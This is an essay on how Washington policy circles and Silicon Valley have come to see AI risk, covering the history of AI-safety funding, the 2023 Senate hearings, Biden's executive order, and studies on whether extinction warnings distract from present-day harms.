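# The East Coast and West Coast Divide in Perceptions of AI Risk in the United States

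## The two communities and how they came to see AI danger, up to 2022

Two places shape most American policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in and around San Francisco build most of the country's leading AI systems, and lawmakers and officials in Washington, D.C., decide what national rules those companies must follow. People who move between the two often remark that each talks about the dangers of AI differently, but they disagree about how. Some say that engineers are frightened and politicians have yet to catch up, while others say that politicians are the frightened ones and engineers see only a product. "Silicon Valley" here means the AI companies, investors and research communities of the San Francisco Bay Area. "Washington policy circles" means members of Congress and their staff, federal officials, and the think tanks and lobbyists who work on national policy.

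Will Rinehart, who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described two cultures in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024). He observed that people in Washington treat AI as a matter of regulatory scope, legislation and litigation, while people in San Francisco talk about safety, risk and alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He drew on about a dozen meetings over the previous year, most of them with people on the fringes of effective altruism, or EA, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation and that supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI's gravest dangers. Nearly all of the people he met were motivated by the possible end of humanity, and few knew much law. Only one had heard of the First Amendment objections to regulating AI, and he had learned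 of them from an article by Rinehart. Rinehart also searched the AI safety community's two main online forums for the court cases that would bear on a government-ordered pause in AI development and found nothing.

Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion after spending a week in Silicon Valley in the spring of 2025 with builders, strategists and staff of AI companies. She wrote in Anchor Change's *Same Reality, Different Worlds* that AI looks like a threat in Washington and like a tool in San Francisco. A few of the people she met had not heard, until she mentioned it, that the House would pass the Take It Down Act that day. The bill was against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

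Rinehart and Harbath agree that the people they met in the AI world paid little attention to law. They contradict each other on who is afraid, partly because they met different Californians. Rinehart talked with people who had built their careers around the risk of extinction, while Harbath talked with people who had products to ship. The people in Washington whom Harbath describes also have different fears. They worry about what technology does to speech, elections, labor and identity, which is not what most worried Rinehart's contacts. Neither writer ran a survey, and a dozen meetings and a week of conversations cannot show how common either attitude is, but they can show that "afraid of AI" is too vague a phrase for comparing two cities.

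### Four questions, and the terms that go with them

People who share one belief about the dangers of AI often part company on the next. Four questions separate most of the positions:

1. Which harms matter?
2. How soon will AI match or surpass people?
3. How likely is a catastrophe?
4. What should government do?

When people talk about AI harms, some mean *present-day harms*, which AI already causes or is accused of causing, such as biased decisions, fraud, job loss and harm to children. Others mean *catastrophic risk*, the risk of very large harms, such as an attack with mass casualties, whether or not they would end humanity. *Existential risk*, the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Rinehart's example of the latter is a global totalitarian state that never falls.

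Discussions of timing usually refer to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Rinehart credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with popularizing the term. A person's *timeline* is their estimate of when either will arrive. In August 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively expected AGI on May 24, 2033. Most of the people Rinehart met dreaded AGI but thought that date was too early.

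People half-jokingly call the estimated probability of doom p(doom). Rinehart passes on a complaint from the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa that people rush to give such a number before they have defined the event, which makes the number meaningless. Much depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the worry, described a "hard takeoff" in which an AI improves itself so effectively that its abilities suddenly leap ahead. Rinehart doubted the common assumption that a faster jump means more danger, and his contacts disagreed with one another about it. He preferred the economist Tyler Cowen's advice to stay agnostic, because every specific story about the far future is improbable.

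On government, an *accelerationist* holds that AI should develop faster and with few restrictions. Most proposals for new safety rules concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because American states also write laws, much of the argument concerns *preemption*, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Here too, a person's answer does not follow from their answers to the earlier questions. Rinehart, a Washington analyst, was much more accelerationist than the Californians he was describing. He argued that if advanced AI lowers mortality, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks for it.

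Sorted this way, the two descriptions fit together fairly well. In Harbath's account, people in Washington focus on present-day harms and want to manage the companies, while Californians think little about harm and even less about government. Rinehart's contacts focus on existential risk, and they too wanted guardrails. So two groups with quite different fears could both ask for rules, while Harbath's Californians, who lived near Rinehart's contacts, hardly knew there was a debate. The coastal labels are also loose. Rinehart counts statehouses as part of his East, which would include California's own legislature, and some of the most important people in his West lived in England.

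### Older accounts of a coastal split

Writers described a gulf between the coasts well before Congress took an interest in AI, and two of their accounts are still useful. In *The Internet Revolution*, a later book edition of their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", Barbrook and Cameron attacked the cult of the dot-com entrepreneur and the faith behind it. *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022) summarizes that faith as a belief system that took shape on the West Coast from the 1970s and joined contradictory but attractive elements. It combined the radical freedom of the counterculture with the free market, and technological determinism, the idea that technology drives society forward whatever anyone decides about it, held the two together. The essay was a polemic by two British critics, and Barbrook discussed its debt to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*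 with Schneider (2023) in *Polemic Becomes Canon*. The essay is poor evidence of what most engineers believed in 1995, but it identified an assumption that later turns up among both optimists and pessimists about AI, that the technology is coming regardless.

In *The Code Is the Law* (1999), Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, distinguished "East Coast Code", the statutes that Congress writes, from "West Coast Code", the software that comes out of Silicon Valley. Both regulate behavior. When Netscape added cookies to its browser in 1995, for example, it changed how much companies could learn about a person online, and no legislature had voted on it. Lessig thought West Coast Code was more effective because it was faster, cheaper and more reliable than legislation, and he expected more and more regulation to take that form. He did not think this was good or bad in itself. But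 he wanted people to ask of software what they already asked of laws, above all whether they could read it, because he argued that secret laws do not count as law and closed software keeps its rules secret.

It was less clear how separate the two kinds of code would remain. *Constructing Reality Bit by Bit*, a review of Lessig's book *Code* in Issues in Science and Technology, took one of the book's main claims to be that software, long the domain of West Coast developers, was coming under the control of East Coast lawmakers. The reviewer noted with some amusement that Lessig had meanwhile moved from Harvard to Stanford. In 2009, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* introduced a lead essay whose author judged the book enormously influential among academics, programmers and people in Silicon Valley, but said it had never really caught on in Washington.

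Lessig's distinction fits the later debate about AI, although he was not writing about AI. Alignment is West Coast Code in his sense because it treats a danger as something to be fixed inside the machine by the people who build it. People who think this way will ask whether the technique works, while people who think in terms of statutes will ask who is liable if it fails.

### The West: from transhumanism to AI safety

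The worry about superintelligence began among technology enthusiasts. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a mailing list active around 1995 whose members were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. (Justen discloses that the main EA funder supports the center for AI journalism where he works.) Bostrom was on the list, as were Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Yudkowsky, then a teenager. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted AI as soon as possible. He wrote that people were suffering and that "the Singularity will solve these problems". The Singularity is the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and sets off runaway progress. At the time, reaching it quickly was the foundation of his ethics.

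Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but he soon changed his mind. In 2001 he wrote "Creating Friendly AI", a technical plan for designing a benevolent system, though he never arrived at an answer that satisfied him. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, its staff were working on the dangers of AI. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley. Yudkowsky still believed that superintelligence was possible and would transform everything, but he now expected the outcome to be bad instead of good.

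The institute presented itself to the public mainly through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford in 2006 with money from the investor Peter Thiel. The fourth summit was held on the East Coast, at the 92nd Street Y in New York. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people paid up to $498 each to hear the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Thiel, who had by then given the institute more than $100,000. According to Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, Michael Vassar of the institute told an audience at the time of the 2010 summit in San Francisco that either robots would kill them and everyone they loved, or they would live forever.

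At a party after that summit, according to Justen, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind in London. Hassabis had prepared for a year. Knowing that Thiel played chess, he talked to him about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are equal in value but have different strengths. He and his partners pitched the company the next day, and Thiel invested about $2.25 million. This was DeepMind's first significant investment, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which drew on New York Times reporting. Yudkowsky, who would do the most to warn of extinction by AI, had thus helped launch one of the companies most likely to build the AI he feared. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind adds that Thiel liked the idea partly because hardly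 anyone else did, and that by late 2012 he refused to invest more because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million.

Fear played a part again in the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Thiel were among the backers who pledged $1 billion to it. The news report *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quotes the founders as saying it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do, or how much damage if people built or used it wrongly. In their founding statement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they said OpenAI would be a nonprofit with no need to earn a return, and would spread AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Justen gives a blunter motive: Altman and Musk wanted to keep Hassabis from creating an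 "AGI dictatorship". This fear is more about power than about runaway machines, and a senator could easily have shared it, but the founders responded in a Californian way, by starting another laboratory.

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's blog had grown into LessWrong, an online community devoted to clear thinking, where people took AGI seriously years before most computer scientists did. Some of its readers became influential in AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group at his previous employer, the payments company Stripe. Paul Christiano, who often wrote on the site, became a leading developer of the method that trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. The seven senior OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust the leadership on safety, also had ties to this community.

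The money came from effective altruism, a movement that started among philosophers in Oxford and was first concerned with extreme poverty. It turned to AI because effective altruists compare causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive counts as eight million deaths. If one also counts everyone who might have lived in later centuries, the figure exceeds that for almost any other cause. People who accepted this method saw even a small chance of extinction as reason enough to act. Critics object that no one can measure the probability, and not everyone agrees that the living have obligations to people who do not yet exist.

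Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away most of their fortune, was at first skeptical of AI risk. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Four years later the foundation made AI risk a priority, and Justen counts more than $530 million in grants to the cause since then.

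In one of the early grants for work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to open a Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks (Open Philanthropy, 2016). *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* noted that it was the foundation's largest grant in the area so far. The center would study alignment, which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) explained to the public as having machines learn what people actually want, instead of relying only on their programmers' initial instructions. The foundation's staff said openly that they also wanted to make the subject more respectable. They knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's rank who cared as much about these risks, and they hoped that a well-funded center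 at a major university would make the subject a normal part of computer science and draw researchers into it. They estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

At the time, Russell also had about $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The decision on that application was months away, and competition was stiff. Staff at the private foundation that funded the center knew of no one else who would consider paying for it soon. Private Bay Area money came first, and the people it supported learned to think about AI risk in the terms their funders used.

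### The East: rights, platforms and China

Washington policy circles came to AI through older disputes, including one over civil rights and privacy. In 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act to keep indecent material on the internet away from children, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) fought it. The lawyer who argued against the law in the Supreme Court said that blocking software would protect children better than a statute. The Court struck down the indecency provisions. According to Lessig, the ACLU then opposed blocking software too, as a threat to free speech. Advocates with this background look for the people whose rights a system infringes, regardless of who built it.

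AI gave them such cases in the mid-2010s. Justen describes an "ethics and bias" camp that formed then in universities and AI companies, and that gained energy from research published in 2016 on racial bias in facial recognition and in the software courts use in sentencing. Timnit Gebru, one of its best-known figures, studied bias at Google until the company controversially fired her in 2020. Much of this work began in Silicon Valley, but its findings suited Washington because Congress had long since outlawed discrimination in hiring, housing and lending. A lawyer who could show that an algorithm treated Black applicants worse had a claim that courts and agencies already knew how to handle, while no comparable claim existed for superintelligence.

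Social media was a second influence. On April 10 and 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to Congress after revelations about the misuse of his users' data. People in the technology industry remember the hearings for Senator Orrin Hatch, who asked how a company could stay in business if its users paid nothing. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." *The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat* (Defense One, 2018), by Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, and Kevin Childs, describes both sides' reactions. The engineers saw how little their lawmakers knew, while the lawmakers saw how little Zuckerberg and his colleagues had thought about the people who might abuse their product. Zuckerberg conceded that his company was idealistic and for most of its history had concentrated on the good that connecting people could do. Many in Congress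 concluded that technology companies would fail to foresee harm and apologize afterward, a rule of thumb they later applied to AI companies.

Silicon Valley also distrusted Washington, and had for longer, with many engineers coming to see their own government as a threat. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed that American intelligence agencies were working to undermine the security of some of Silicon Valley's products. A 2017 commentary in Fortune argued that this ended a friendly relationship, which had not recovered since. CNAS and the Copia Institute's *The Rocky Relationship Between Washington & Silicon Valley*, written early in Donald Trump's first term, gives a milder account, in which President Obama and his defense secretary, Ash Carter, had brought the two sides closer than they had been in decades. Both accounts can be true if the outreach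 was an attempt to repair the relationship.

In *Policymakers are from Mars, Tech Company Engineers are from Venus*, Zegart had already called this estrangement the "suit-hoodie divide." She attributed part of it to conflicts of interest, but thought the larger and less visible part was cultural. Policymakers and engineers held different views of what government is for, how change happens, and what makes a career worthwhile. She added that culture is hard to see and measure, a caution that later writers have not always repeated.

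According to the article with Childs, Congress then had 222 lawyers and eight engineers. On the Senate Armed Services Committee, 17 of the 25 members were lawyers and one was an engineer. After the Second World War, a veteran lived in seven of every ten homes on a typical street, compared with two in ten by 2018. One executive told the authors that none of the engineers at his company had ever seen anyone from the military. The article also describes an age gap, since people with thirty years' experience tend to be powerful in Washington but obsolete in Silicon Valley. These figures establish that the two groups had different backgrounds, but not, by themselves, that the backgrounds produced different beliefs.

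Zegart and Childs worried most about China. They quoted Keith Hennessey, a former White House economic adviser, who suggested asking people to complete a sentence about what China is to the United States. He predicted that policymakers of both parties would say "competitor" or "adversary", while technology leaders would say "supplier", "investor" or "potential market". This was a guess, not a poll result, and views within the industry varied more than it implied. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's innovation office in Silicon Valley, told Fortune (2019) that smaller firms underrated the threat from foreign players like China. The same article described the biggest companies as acutely aware of foreign spying.

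The sharpest clash came over Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 that used Google's help to develop AI that could pick out objects in drone video. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and Google let the contract lapse. Both sides believed that AI could do serious harm, but the employees feared what the American military would do with it, while officials feared that the military would have to do without it. Officials also resented that Google was helping to build a censored search engine for China at the same time. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said "we're the good guys" and called the companies' reluctance inexplicable.

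Zegart and Childs also wrote that for technologists, technology "holds the promise of a brighter future", and that engineers focus on making things work and think little about who might abuse them. They published this at the end of 2018, a short drive from the Berkeley center, which had opened two years earlier. Harbath described Silicon Valley in similar terms more than six years later, and there is no reason to think the description false. The people seriously worried about superintelligence were a small part of the Bay Area, and a visitor from the defense world could easily miss them.

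In 2018, Congress responded to concerns about China by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, so the divide did not prevent leaders of the two communities from working together. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners stressed the danger that a rival would get ahead. They warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and urged the government to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

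In one week of October 2022, the Biden administration acted on both of Washington's concerns. On October 4, the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Justen counts among the achievements of the ethics-and-bias camp. Its nonbinding principles included safe and effective systems, protection against discrimination by algorithms, privacy, notice when an automated system is in use, and the option to appeal to a human being.

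The rules the Commerce Department issued on October 7 were binding. Anyone who wanted to sell China the most advanced AI chips, or the American equipment for making them, now needed a license, which the department would usually refuse. Officials set the threshold for chips by how much calculation a chip can do and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. The speed of exchange matters because training a large model requires linking thousands of chips so that they work as one. The officials' stated reasons were China's weapons programs, its military planning and its surveillance of its own people, not extinction or the loss of human control over AI. Yet the rules restricted computing power, which frontier AI depends on, and they lasted. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that American chip controls, along with a shortage of capital, were still holding Chinese laboratories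 back. Officials had chosen to control computing power almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That order of events still surprised the San Francisco writer Jasmine Sun when she described a visit to the capital in jasmi.news' *my week with the AI populists*.

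## 2023: Warnings of extinction reach Washington

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week after the letter, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that AI development should stop altogether. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind these models, left Google to warn about the danger. The news was now covering an argument that people had been making for two decades on mailing lists and in Berkeley offices.

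### Altman before the senators

On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened what he called the first in a series of hearings to write the rules of AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records that he began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice by software trained on his floor speeches. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who led the hearings with him, said they could not have held this one a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness." Hawley said he did not know whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb.

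Blumenthal listed harms that had already happened, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation, but his biggest fear was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. He said that Congress had failed to act on social media and now had an obligation to do better on AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal read this back to him and suggested that he might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs and did not correct him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, then pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied, without mentioning extinction, that he feared he and his industry would "cause significant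 harm to the world," which could happen in many ways.

Altman then asked for regulation, which GeekWire (2023) called a marked contrast with earlier technology leaders. He told the senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023). The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) adds that he proposed a new American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licenses. He wanted the agency to watch the few companies able to train such systems, including his own, and to leave small firms and academic researchers alone.

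Christina Montgomery of IBM, a New York company, told the same senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her approach, a bank that uses a model to reject loan applicants would have to follow rules, but the laboratory that trained the model would not. Altman's approach would supervise the laboratory before anyone used the model. That makes much more sense if the danger lies in what a model can do than if it lies in how people use it.

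### One sentence, hundreds of names

Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

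The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading laboratories, all signed. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and Stuart Russell. According to the release, no leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, was among the few politicians who signed, though he was voicing doubts by 2024.

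The Center for AI Safety explained in a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would let them see how many others shared their concern. The statement is a single sentence with no probability, date or policy, so a scientist who wanted to halt AI development could sign it alongside an executive who was racing to build the next model. It was strong evidence of what people in the field were willing to say in public, but it gave senators no guidance on what to do about the risk.

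Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that industry and governments should address both immediate risks, such as misinformation, and the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence. Critics soon said that attention to the future threat was hindering efforts to address the immediate risks.

### A licensing plan and nine forums

Blumenthal and Hawley held two more hearings that year. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists the nine people who testified at the three hearings of 2023. Five were technology company executives and four were professors. None came from a civil rights group or a union.

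By the second hearing, in July, where Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal was talking about superhuman AI that might be only a couple of years away, but he did not advocate stopping it. He said that some experts wanted a pause, but that he did not expect one because the country was in a gold rush with few law enforcers. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had similarly said in May that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. Booker was also optimistic, telling the hearing that technology had made this the best time in history to be alive and that he was excited about what came next.

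Leach argues that senators absorbed from the industry this sense of inevitability, a belief in AI's enormous benefits, and the idea that American companies were building it for American values. The vice president of the chipmaker NVIDIA used the same image of the genie. Leach is a severe critic of AI companies, and she offers representative quotations instead of counts, so her study cannot show how widely senators held these beliefs or where each senator got them. It does show that a lawmaker could accept both the West Coast's warnings and its older assumption that the technology is coming regardless. Such a lawmaker would look for ways to supervise the laboratories rather than try to stop them.

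In September the two senators published a framework for such a law. Senator Blumenthal's office described a plan requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a license from an independent oversight body. To keep the license, companies would have to manage risks, test models before release and report serious incidents, and the body could audit them. Altman had asked for something very similar in May. In June the head of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on security and emerging technology, had told a House committee that a new agency might be needed to license AI software.

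The rest of the framework came from older Washington concerns. Companies developing facial recognition, a central worry of the civil rights camp, would also need licenses. People could sue if an AI system violated their privacy or civil rights. Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI companies. The senators also wanted to prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, limit AI products for children, keep advanced models and chips away from China, and give people a right to human review of automated decisions. The framework could address both Altman's fears and Blumenthal's, at least on paper, but Congress never enacted it.

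In a separate effort, Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings for senators from September to December, called AI Insight Forums. As Ryan-Mosely reported for MIT Technology Review, the guest list for the first forum heavily favored technology executives, and early news coverage focused on Elon Musk's talk of "civilizational risks." The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was not part of the conversations with Schumer's office at first. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, was disappointed that his effort so heavily emphasized measures like AI audits, which would leave poorly funded outsiders to police giant companies. She also thought fear-mongering about future harms could distract from what government could do immediately for people AI was already affecting.

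The later meetings dealt largely with present-day concerns such as work, elections, privacy and copyright. After the fourth forum, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, spoke first of the "very real harms" that biased AI could do, especially to marginalized communities. Only the eighth forum, on December 6, had "doomsday scenarios" in its title, and Schumer invited doubters even to that one. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, spoke for Data & Society, an institute that studies how AI affects people's lives now. Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, urged senators to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims, because people had also predicted that earlier technologies would escape human control.

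### Fellows and think tanks

Public testimony was one route into Washington, and funded staff were another. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid for Russell's center in Berkeley, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relays that Schumer's three chief partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that were developing AI rules.

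The main channel was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical knowledge and places them in government for a year or two. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed money and that Good Ventures, the other foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The practice was legal, and Lazzaro attributes it to a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries. She compares it with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on lobbying the federal government in 2022. The fellowships cost much less and put people to work in the offices where bills are drafted, whereas lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

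The fellows' influence is harder to establish. Blumenthal's case is suggestive, because a former OpenAI employee worked for him and he proposed the licensing that OpenAI wanted. But he could have taken the idea from Altman, who had already proposed it to him in person and on the record. Some people in Washington also worried about advanced AI without having been placed there by this network. One was Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, who in May 2023 called in Politico Magazine for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

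The larger sums went to the RAND Corporation, which has advised the American military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 because, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), the foundation had been impressed by the past work of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He used the money for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a second gift of $10.5 million in October, which brought the year's total to $16 million. Matheny could spend both gifts as he saw fit, and he put part of the second toward RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China.

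Matheny's career shows that assigning people to coasts can be misleading. He had run an intelligence research agency, founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, and worked in Biden's White House. He also had longtime ties to effective altruism, according to VentureBeat. Until the end of 2023, he sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The trustees hold no stake in Anthropic, but Matheny had a formal role at a frontier developer while the think tank he headed was advising the White House, which was then writing rules for such companies.

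### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. In December, Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND staff had helped draft the order and that RAND had backed several of its provisions, including the reporting rules for the most powerful models.

These rules depended on how much arithmetic it took to train a model. Biden ordered any company that used more than 10^26 additions and multiplications (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train one model to notify the government. The company also had to report how it was protecting the model from theft and what it had found when testers tried to make the model do dangerous things. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.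 A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the 10^26 limit in eleven and a half days.

No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's dangers until it exists. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, and the threshold doesn't account for how a model will be used. A hiring program that rejects Black applicants needs only a tiny fraction of that computation. Officials had already come to see computing power as something to ration because of China when they issued the October 2022 chip rules, and the people worried about extinction now gave them a second reason to track it.

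This was one part of a very long order, and most of the rest had other parents.

| What Biden ordered | Whose concern it met |
|---|---|
| Reports on models above the computing limits, including the results of safety tests | AI safety researchers, through RAND |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA bought with federal research money | Biosecurity experts, many of them also worried about catastrophic risk |
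| Proposed rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | National security officials worried about China |
| Guidance against discrimination by algorithms in housing, federal benefits and contracting | Civil rights groups and the ethics-and-bias camp |
| Principles to protect workers from harm when employers adopt AI | Unions and labor officials |
| Guidance on labeling content made by AI | Officials worried about fraud and disinformation |
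| Easier visas for AI specialists | Technology companies |

Only the first row is based on reporting about who helped draft the order. The others are inferences from who had been asking for such measures. Joy Buolamwini, whose research on facial recognition did much to start the ethics-and-bias camp, called the order "quite comprehensive." But the reporting duty was new. Less than six months after the extinction statement, companies had a binding federal obligation that stemmed largely from the Bay Area's fears. It lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

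### Did the warnings crowd out present-day harms?

Bordelon's articles charged that the network was pulling lawmakers toward speculative dangers and away from people AI was already hurting, and that this suited the leading AI companies. Lazzaro quotes the October article as saying critics feared the focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms." By the end of December, in an article that VentureBeat quotes, Bordelon was describing a "small army" of effective altruists in the capital, and an anonymous biosecurity researcher was calling it "an epic infiltration."

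Some of the sharpest critics lived on the West Coast. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems at the University of California, Berkeley, and attended Schumer's first forum, said in June 2023 that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on that day. A Nature editorial the same month called for an end to talk of tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, is based on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, had long disputed that an AI takeover was likely. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that AI would progress through many small advances spread over many organizations, leaving no single machine able to take over suddenly. If Hanson was right,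 attention to a takeover was wasted even if it didn't distract from other problems. Researchers can at least try to measure the distraction Raji described.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In three online experiments in 2024, they divided 10,800 people, mostly Americans, into four groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

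The existential headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even made people think AI slightly more capable of immediate harm. One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again of a larger group in the third experiment.

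The simple version of the charge, that frightened people stop caring about bias, looks wrong. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with near-term harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, and they concluded that talk of extinction had failed to do so. Such talk would therefore be a poor way to draw voters' attention away from present-day harms.

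The experiments are weaker evidence about lawmakers. Reading five headlines on a screen is a poor substitute for a year of briefings, and committee time is limited, so a senator who cares about two problems may have time to write a bill on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

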